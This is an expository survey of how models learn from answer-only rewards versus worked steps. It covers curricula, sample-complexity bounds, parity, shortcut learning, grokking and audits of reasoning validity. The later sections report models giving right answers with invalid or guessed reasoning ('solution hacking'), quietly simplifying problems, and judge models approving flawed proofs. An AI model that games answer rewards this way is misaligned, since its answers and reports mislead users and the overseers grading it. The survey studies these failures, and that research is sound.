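To see if easy examples also help real language models, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on systems of arithmetic equations. Each equation defines a variable in terms of others, and the model has to find the value of one variable. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. The researchers tested all the models on the same difficulty-15 problems.

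| Training problems | Accuracy on difficulty-15 problems |
|---|---|
| Difficulty 15 only | 52.9% |
| Difficulties 1 to 15, equally mixed | 96.2% |
| Difficulties 1 to 10, equally mixed | 91.6% |

The model in the last row was trained only on problems easier than those in the test, but it scored almost 39 points more than the model trained only on problems as hard as the test's. Mixed training also helped a small model that the researchers had pre-trained on worked solutions to easier versions of the task. At difficulty 20, it scored 43.2% after training on hard problems alone and 84.8% after mixed training. Because mixed training also provides more variety, the researchers ran another comparison that held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget. Including easy problems still helped substantially.

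These results support the prediction that easy problems help, though they don't show that a language model learns nothing without them. The theorem allows every training example to be easy, but language models trained only on very easy problems failed on the hard ones.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then looked at the traces, using a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. An efficient solver would trace the chain back from the target variable and then calculate the values forwards. Another language model classified 100 correct solutions, 98 of them as following exactly this procedure. On this task, an answer reward produced a sound and efficient method that nobody had shown the model during reinforcement learning. But the audit covered only correct solutions to one kind of artificial problem and relied on a language model's judgement. Ran-Milo and colleagues also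 think it would be much harder to calculate the values without first finding the chain, which leaves less room for a shortcut than in multiple-choice questions or familiar word problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a similar explanation of how models come to solve problems they previously couldn't. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 1.2% of the time, so it rarely gets a reward on long problems. Practice on shorter problems might raise its accuracy to 95% per step. It would then complete 20 steps without a mistake 36% of the time, often enough to start learning from the long problems.

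### How many attempts it takes to learn from answers

Easy problems matter because a right or wrong answer at the end of a long reasoning trace is weak evidence about any one step. Several groups have tried to calculate how many more attempts a learner needs when it gets feedback only on the outcome. Most of their results concern the reward a learner can reach, regardless of whether its reasoning is valid.

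The most favourable comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They consider a learner with a fixed collection of recorded attempts, each labelled with its total reward. The learner looks for a set of step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then uses them as if someone had graded every step. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals. One receipt reveals little, but many receipts for different baskets will determine the prices. The error from estimating the step rewards is at most proportional to

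H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ)/n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, N the number of possible reward functions under consideration, δ the accepted chance that the bound fails, and C a measure of how well the recorded attempts cover the choices that a good solver would make. For a given error, the number of attempts needed grows with the cube of H. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcomes are statistically no harder to learn from than graded steps, apart from factors of this kind, and that any larger gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

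The result depends on how coverage is measured. Suppose a good solver always makes the right choice at each of 20 steps, and the recorded attempts make it half the time. At each step, the good solver is twice as likely to choose correctly, so C is 2 when measured step by step. Over a whole attempt, it is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to make all 20 right choices, so C is 2²⁰ when measured over whole attempts. Jia and colleagues need only the step-by-step measure, because in their setting different attempts pass through the same intermediate states. If the learner overestimated the rewards before a shared state and underestimated those after it, the errors might cancel in one attempt, but not in every combination of beginnings and endings that meet at that state.

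For a language model, though, the state is normally all the text so far. Two traces that differ in their third word never reach the same state again, even if both later establish that there are 96 cookies. Jia and colleagues point out that the step-by-step measure then becomes essentially the same as the measure for whole attempts, which can grow exponentially with length. To benefit from their result, a learner would have to recognise when differently worded traces are at the same point in the argument.

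Their other important assumption is that the total reward is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that under this assumption the number of attempts must grow with the fourth power of H. The best known lower limit with graded steps is the third power, so seeing only outcomes requires roughly H times as many attempts. But if an attempt succeeds only when every step is right, the number of attempts needed can double with each extra step, even with a coverage measure of no more than 2.

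An example is a door that opens only when every switch in a row is in the right position. If the recorded attempts set each switch at random, almost all of them fail, and a failure reveals next to nothing about any one switch. Ren and Xie's bound implies that a learner would need more than 262,000 attempts to do reasonably well with 20 switches, and about 275 billion with 40. If someone graded each switch separately, one attempt would reveal all the right positions.

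A valid proof also needs every step to be right, so the second assumption seems closer to mathematical reasoning. But the switches are a worst case, because they represent a learner with no better than an even chance at each step, whereas a pre-trained model is already likely to take many of the right steps. If it got each step right 95% of the time, it would complete all 20 steps on more than a third of its attempts. The exponential bound is more relevant to problems that require a long series of steps the model is not already likely to take.

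Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how far back from the answer a learner can judge a step. A model may recover from a mistake or go wrong after a good step, so each later step shrinks the statistical difference between the outcomes of good and bad steps. If a fraction η of that difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to judge a step k places before the end grows as (1/η)^k. In one of Emadi's examples, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 places back when η is 0.9, but only about 32 when it is 0.7. Sampling more responses from the same point has limited benefit if their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them carries no more information than ten independent ones.

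Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' assumptions don't hold here, because coverage worsens exponentially with length. However, in the bound, each step is learned separately. In the chain task, the right move is the same at every step, so a model can learn it near the end of the chain, where the evidence is strong, and use it at much earlier steps.

Learning from answer rewards can be hard even when a problem has few steps. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that gather their own attempts as they go. They found a favourable result like that of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie under a similar coverage condition. But they also constructed two-step problems where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With graded steps, it grows roughly with the square of the number of features.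 Other assumptions give much milder gaps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers a verifier, which is a model that learns to judge solutions, and assumes that no step in a chain is redundant. It estimates that learning from graded steps takes about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100.

### Why parity is hard to learn from labels

Under label supervision, the learner sees the right answer to every question, so it doesn't have to find one by trial and error. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) ask how many such examples a learner needs when a fixed but unknown rule produces each answer through a chain of T tokens. Some learners see only the last token, which is the answer, and others see the whole chain. If the family of possible rules is not too flexible, the number of examples needed to learn from answers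 alone grows at most in proportion to T. Almost any slower rate is possible, depending on the family. If the learner sees the whole chain, the number doesn't grow with T.

Linear growth is much better than the exponential growth in the switch problem, because every labelled question provides some information about the rule. But these results concern only the number of examples and assume unlimited computation. Even when labels contain enough information to identify a rule, gradient training (the gradual adjustment of weights that developers use for language models) may be unable to find it.

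Parity is the standard example. The question is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones in certain positions is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner isn't told which positions count. Suppose they are the first, third and fourth. For the string 10110 the answer is 1, because all three of those bits are ones. A learner that has identified the first and third positions but missed the fourth will be right on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than guessing. Because nearly right rules score no better than completely wrong ones, training has no gradient to follow.

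The labels contain enough information to find the hidden positions. Each label gives an equation about them, and Gaussian elimination, a standard algebraic method, can solve the equations for d bits using a number of examples roughly proportional to d. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove that ordinary gradient training on the answers can't find the positions efficiently. Gradient training averages the signal over many examples, but the average is almost the same whichever positions determine the answer, and adding examples can make the problem harder.

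*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that when only k of the d positions matter, common types of network need on the order of d^(k−1) training steps. Researchers have proved this in some special cases. With 100 bits, that would be about 10,000 steps for three hidden positions and 10¹⁸ for ten.

Intermediate steps turn the same function into a series of easy ones. A worked solution for 10110 would keep a running result, which is 1 after the first bit, 0 after the third and 1 after the fourth. Each step combines only two bits, so a model trained on the running results can learn every step separately. Kim and Suzuki show that this kind of supervision makes parity efficiently learnable when only some positions count. For the case where every position counts, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee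 for a model that writes intermediate steps than for one that must answer directly.

Letting a model write steps may not be enough if the reward still depends only on the answer. Barzilai and colleagues analyse a model that goes through the string and decides whether to include each bit in a running result. A correct choice at one position helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For d bits, the task-advantage ratio of a correct choice therefore exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d−1), which is about one part in 524,000 for 20 bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* reports that fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning fails on a related task, a chain of small parities. Training succeeds if the model sees part of the worked solution and has to complete the rest, with the amount shown adjusted as it learns.

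Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are often like parity, because a trace with one mistake usually has a better chance of reaching the right answer than a trace with several. They also analyse a problem in which each mistake reduces the chance of a right answer by a fixed factor. If each mistake halves it, a correct choice at any step makes a right answer twice as likely as a mistake would, however long the chain is.

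## What models learn from labels without reasoning

A model trained on labels answers directly, so it produces no reasoning trace to read or alter. Researchers can still change the input to see how the answer changes, or examine the network's internal activity, to test whether the model follows a general procedure and whether its skill transfers. They have found many shortcuts, but also a network that had learned a correct general method.

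### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans became a scientific sensation because he seemed to count and understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that he had learned to respond to subtle expressions on the questioner's face, and that he failed when he couldn't see it. Researchers now use his name for models that rely on similar cues.

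Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "car" and "horse". The classifier scored well on the test photographs. The researchers then worked backwards from its output to calculate how much each pixel contributed to the decision. For many horse pictures, the largest contribution came from the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Cutting out the tag made the classifier much less likely to answer "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

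The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag also helped on the test. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that a program had gathered the images from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Organisers and participants in the competition that used these images overlooked the watermark for years.

A second network, which had already learned from other images before training on these, relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag barely changed its answers. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, recognising them by the padding the researchers had added to make the photographs square. On aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky at their edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the results by hand, and noticed it only after a program had grouped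 similar explanations together.

Language models have learned shortcuts too. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right by checking that the important words in the second sentence also appear in the first. But the same check would lead it to conclude, wrongly, that "The actor was paid by the judge" also implies "The actor paid the judge". In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 pairs in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in the other 261.

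They used templates to generate 30,000 test pairs. A model could get half of them right through word overlap or two narrower versions of the same shortcut. All four models they tested did well on MNLI's own test and almost always got that half right. On the other half, most scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. The strongest model, BERT, did better on some types of sentence than on others. None of the conclusions below follows from its premise.

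| Premise | Conclusion | BERT's accuracy on this type |
|---|---|---|
| The actor and the doctor saw the artist. | The actor saw the doctor. | 39% |
| The judge called the lawyer. | The lawyer called the judge. | 0% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The doctor resigned. | 49% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0% |

People found these sentences harder than the ones in MNLI, but they didn't make the same mistakes as BERT. Online workers got 75% right when the conclusion followed and 77% when it didn't. BERT seemed to have the necessary grammatical ability, since earlier work had found that it could match verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues think the training labels did too little to make it use this ability when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

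The researchers then added 30,000 pairs like those in their test to the training data, an increase of about 8%. After this, most of the models did very well. But when the researchers left some types of sentence out of the added pairs, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. For example, when the added pairs included many passive sentences with conclusions that didn't follow but none with conclusions that did, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences with conclusions that did follow.

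Shortcuts matter more in medicine. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used a common method to train models to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources matched the labels perfectly. The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

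Simpler networks had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. To identify the shortcuts, they swapped the left/right markers between images, because the style of these markers differed between the sources. Giving an image the marker more common among positive cases raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and these swaps had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. The models also responded to the position of the patient's shoulders.

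Testing a model at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, so it could help a model classify cases in either one. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease.

More careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast that would reveal the label. It found them in a collection made by computer scientists but not in three assembled by medical professionals. However, one of those three supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, and models trained on that dataset also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

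### When two procedures fit the same labels

A shortcut and a sound method have the same loss if they give the correct label the same probability. If every photograph of a horse in a training set contained a tag and no other photograph did, training on more photographs like these would give no reason to prefer a network that detects horses to one that detects tags.

The result then depends on the network's inductive bias, which is its disposition to learn some procedures more readily than others. This bias comes from the network's design, its starting weights and the way training adjusts them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects it to the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if any rule at all could have produced the data, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other on average. A learner that does well on unseen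 cases must therefore favour some rules over others, and it will do badly where those rules are wrong.

The shortcuts above didn't fit their training data perfectly. Most of the horse photographs had no tag, and MNLI contained 261 pairs that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut. But those pairs were only about one in 1,500 training examples, so getting them wrong added very little to the average loss. In 133 of them, the premise contained a negation and the conclusion didn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever it found that pattern. A large enough network can also memorise the remaining exceptions.

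A network trained only on labels can still learn a general method rather than a shortcut, because its inductive bias can favour that method even over memorising the training data perfectly.

### A network that learned to add on a circle

The best-known example comes from modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 does the same with 113 numbers, so 100 + 50 is 37.

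In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables for operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no digits and no indication of which numbers were larger. The loss depended only on the answer. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of the division table. It got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps, but barely improved on the rest until step 100,000. By about a million steps, it was almost perfect on the rest too. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

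Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113 and analysed its weights to discover what it had learned (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They found that the network turned numbers into angles, added the angles using trigonometry, and chose the answer that best matched the result.

The 12-hour clock shows how this works. To add 9 and 5, give each hour 30°, so that 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine:

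- For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1.
- For 5, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5.

It then combines them using two standard identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is the position of 2 o'clock. The network still has to turn this into an answer. It gives every possible answer a score by multiplying the two cosines, multiplying the two sines, and adding the products:

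score = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

where C is the angle of the possible answer. The score is highest, at 1, when C is also 60°.

The hours on either side of the right answer score 0.87, close to the right answer's score of 1. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation with different angles per number and adds up the scores. On the clock, a second calculation could use 150° per hour.

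| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer gets the full score in both calculations, while neighbouring answers score high in one and low in the other. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five such sets of angles, which they called key frequencies.

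To test whether the network uses the waves found in its activity, the researchers removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output significantly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. A sum of the predicted scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual outputs. These results are much stronger evidence of a general procedure than a high test score would be.

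The same methods showed that the network memorised its training data during the first 1,400 passes through it. From then until pass 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric method, but its answers to unseen additions remained poor. They improved suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network removed what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised solution had been adding noise that drowned out the general one. Someone testing the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised its training data, although much of the general method was already in place.

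Memorisation and the trigonometric method both fit the training data, so the loss alone did little to move the network from one to the other. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch mainly to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight shrinks towards zero unless the loss keeps restoring it. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of separate sums, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or another method of discouraging complicated solutions, their networks never generalised.

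However, weight decay isn't always necessary. Power and colleagues didn't use it in their million-step experiment. In other experiments, they found that random noise in training also helped, although weight decay helped most and more than halved the data the network needed. Delayed generalisation also occurs outside transformers and arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in methods as simple as linear regression.

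Longer training doesn't always lead to a general method either. After 100,000 steps, Power and colleagues' networks had only memorised their training examples of x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. As with parity, training can fail to find a rule that the labels determine. Networks that learn modular addition can do so in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a study that named the trigonometric method "clock", found an alternative called "pizza", and showed that one network can use several methods in parallel.

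### Whether a different method can be understanding

The network learning addition modulo 113 was given symbols with no digits or order, so it had to infer from the answers how they were related. It couldn't begin with the textbook method, which is to add the numbers and then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

The network's method works because addition modulo 113 has the same structure as turning around a circle in 113 equal steps. A mathematician would recognise this as a good reason. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm "clever" and says it relies on representing numbers as rotations. By contrast, Skemp's pupil who misplaced the decimal point followed a textbook rule without knowing why it worked. A method's resemblance to the textbook is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

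The network learned a general procedure rather than a shortcut, without seeing any working. Its skill transfers to the 70% of additions that it didn't see in training. But it can't take a sum in words or a different modulus as input, and it can't explain its answers or find an error in someone else's. By Hills's standard, which requires a person to explain the connection between reasons and conclusion, it doesn't understand addition. It can be said to understand addition only in the narrow sense that it gets its answers by a method that is correct for every case it can receive.

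### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues looked for something similar in physics and didn't find it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them.

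Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position, without using forces as training targets. On new orbits, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of correct forces, reasoning that a model that had learned Newton's law would need only a few examples to predict the rest.

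Its predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

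That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the first model could hardly have inferred it from positions. But distance can be inferred from positions, and three of the five formulas still left it out. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned rules of thumb that didn't carry over to the new task.

They found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. Their models learned from lists of moves and suggested a legal next move about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to have learned little more about the board than they needed to predict the next move.

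A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), found that the result with orbits depended heavily on how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by an unrelated symbol. The later paper found that the trained model had only partly learned which symbols stood for nearby places. A circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds in its internal representation, so the model couldn't accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

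Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many earlier positions each model could use and measured how accurately they could read different quantities from its internal activity. The figures below are R² values, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Earlier positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
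|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the model could fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it had to rely on how the planet was moving at that moment. Over a short time t, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t²

and gravity determines the acceleration. The first two terms come directly from the input, so the model mainly has to work out the third. In both cases it learned from positions alone, and the limit on its input determined which kind of regularity it found.

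Reading a force from a network's activity is a weaker test than the one Vafa and colleagues used, because it doesn't show that the network uses the force or could apply it to a new problem. The sun's pull was the same in every simulation, so the model never had to take different masses into account. The model that represented forces precisely was also worse at long-range prediction than the one that fitted ellipses, because fitting an ellipse to many positions is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by their accuracy would have kept the model that fitted ellipses.

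### What decides between a shortcut and a general method

Making the model or the dataset larger doesn't reliably remove shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues' model still learned them after training on 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues found that giving each symbol a larger internal representation helped little, while dividing space into fewer intervals helped a great deal. Pretraining on other data seems to be more useful. The network pretrained on other images didn't rely on the horse tags, and BERT, which was pretrained on a large amount of text, did better than the other models on several of McCoy and colleagues' sentence types. All these models are small by current standards, so their failure rates are weak evidence about today's language models. They are more useful for studying why training favours one procedure over another.

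The variety of the training data can matter even if every example fits the shortcut. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task in which a special symbol appears twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time:

b f d ★ K a c e ★ → K

The general method is to find the first star and copy the letter after it. But in the training data, the number of letters before the first star always equalled the number between the answer and the second star, so the answer was always the middle symbol (here K, the fifth of nine). A model could get every training example right by learning to copy the middle symbol.

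Kawata and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the general method if the training sequences vary enough in length. The model has to learn the shortcut separately for each length, because the middle is the fifth symbol of nine but the sixth of eleven. Each length strengthens a different connection in the network. Looking for the earlier star works at every length, so all the examples strengthen the same connection.

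The proof measures variety by comparing the strongest of the separate connections with their total. If q is the share of training examples with n letters before the first star, the measure is

R = (largest value of q/n) / (sum of q/n over all lengths)

R is 1 if n is always 3, but falls to 0.27 if n is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8. The model learns the general method when R is low enough, and the shortcut when R is too high. More kinds of special symbol make the general method harder to learn, because each kind gets a smaller share of the examples. In experiments, a three-layer transformer with ordinary training also relied less on the shortcut as variety increased, although the change was more gradual.

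Difficulty also matters. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to decide which points in a network of points and lines have a path between them. A two-layer model got almost every random network right, including ones not in its training data. But on two separate chains of ten points, it almost never got the whole network right. It seemed to treat two points as connected if both had many lines attached, a rule that usually works in random networks.

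The model could have learned to trace paths, the best general method available to it, instead of counting lines. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can correctly trace every path of up to 3^L steps, but not every longer path. For two layers the limit is nine steps, the length of a ten-point chain. But the training data included some connected points that were more than nine steps apart. Counting lines often gave the right answer for these points, where tracing paths would give the wrong one, so training strengthened the shortcut.

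In the experiments, adding layers didn't solve the problem, but removing graphs with overlong paths from the training data did. The same two-layer transformer then succeeded on the separate chains. A few overlong paths did no harm. Training data that was too easy caused a different failure. A one-layer model, which can trace up to three steps, handled only short chains after training on paths of at most two steps. It did best when the training data included paths up to its limit but none beyond it.

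## Whether right answers come with valid reasoning

The validity of a trace is the easiest of the five properties to test. Researchers collect solutions from a trained model, and a person or another model grades the steps. This lets researchers count false positives, meaning right answers with invalid reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model used the trace to reach its answer or could solve a different problem.

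### Right answers to olympiad problems

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, audited DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for correct answers. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 competition problems, of which 146 require an answer and the rest a proof. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the models' solutions alongside official ones. Each verdict then went through three rounds of review, each by a different annotator. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

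| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection of online olympiad problems | 56 | 52 | 30 (58%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (50%) |

Half of the right answers were false positives. The flaws included circular arguments, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and guesses from examples. For example, a problem might ask for the maximum number of bishops that can stand on an n × n chessboard without attacking one another. A model could work out that the answer is 2, 4 and 6 for n = 2, 3 and 4, and answer 2n − 2 based on the pattern. That would be right, and the pattern is some reason to believe it, but the solution wouldn't explain why the pattern continues. The false positives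 in this audit can therefore range from sensible conjectures to nonsense.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes similar behaviour on science questions and calls it "solution hacking". The model guesses, searches through candidates, or picks an answer first and then checks it, without doing the derivation that the question was meant to test. Some of these traces can still be valid, because a search that covers every case does establish its answer.

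The choice of problems probably raises the rate of false positives, because Olympiad problems are hard to prove but many have short answers that a good guesser can find. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites an audit of 455 problems from IMO shortlists with even worse results. Only 14.3% of OpenAI o3-mini's right answers came with a fully correct solution, and none of DeepSeek-R1's did.

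Guo and colleagues suggest that rewarding answers alone encourages shortcuts, but they audited only models that had already been trained this way, so their figures can't show what the training changed. For example, if 50% of right answers had sound solutions after training, that would be an improvement if the base models' share had been 30%, but a decline if it had been 70%.

### University-level proofs

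When a problem asks for a proof, graders assess the reasoning directly, and there is no separate answer to guess. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 272 problems from ten subjects, at late undergraduate to early graduate level. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed for small gaps in the exposition.

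The experts gave 67.7% of the proofs a passing grade. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 86.4% of the problems, and GPT-5 Pro passed 76.8%. These rates aren't comparable with those from MathOlympiadEval, because the models were newer and the problems were different. A model also got zero if it returned nothing after several retries, so not every failure was a flawed argument.

Results varied widely between subjects around these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem in differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that a proof about differential equations often follows a standard recipe, while one in combinatorics may require constructing something new. Some models made a hard problem easier without noting the change. For example, in an algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, they assumed the graph was finite so that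 their induction would terminate.

The models' good results don't seem to come from reciting solutions from the internet. Gonzalez and colleagues reworded every problem and searched for existing solutions. They found solutions for 88 problems and none for 126 (the rest were unclear), and the models' pass rates on the two groups differed by about one percentage point.

### How far to trust a judge model

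A thousand hours of expert time is expensive, so most audits use a language model as the judge. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models mark the same proofs that the experts marked. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Share of all proofs it passed | Share of flawed proofs it passed | Flawed share of the proofs it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 18% |
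| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts' 67.7%, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. If a judge passed every proof, 32% of the proofs it passed would be flawed, so approval from Llama 4 Maverick was very weak evidence that a proof was valid.

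More detailed instructions didn't help. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.69 under one marking scheme and 0.67 under a stricter one. Two of the judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on olympiad proofs that people had already graded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The judges averaged between 76.6% and 87.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began to reject correct proofs.

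Naik and colleagues also examined how judges miss errors. A judge sometimes repeats the faulty step in its own analysis and accepts it, or identifies a missing argument, supplies it, and credits the proof for it. One of their prompts uses the tendency to supply missing arguments by asking the judge to repair the proof, then reject the original if it needed more than a trivial repair. Combining twelve verdicts from varied prompts, and accepting a proof only if at least eight were favourable, raised one small model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset.

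When a problem has a final answer, a judge can also go wrong by solving the problem itself, seeing that the answers match, and assuming that the reasoning is valid. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* introduces a test set made up entirely of solutions with right answers and invalid steps, so a judge that only checks the answer will always fail.

### Counting horses and solving puzzles

False positives also occur outside mathematics. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, trained a model that reads pictures and text. One training question asked how many horses were in a picture of a pasture. The model described two black horses, a pink one, and another pink one in the lower right corner, partly hidden by a fence. It answered 4, which was correct, but there was no horse behind the fence, and the model had overlooked a pale pony on the far left. The two mistakes cancelled out, so a reward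 for the correct answer would have reinforced both.

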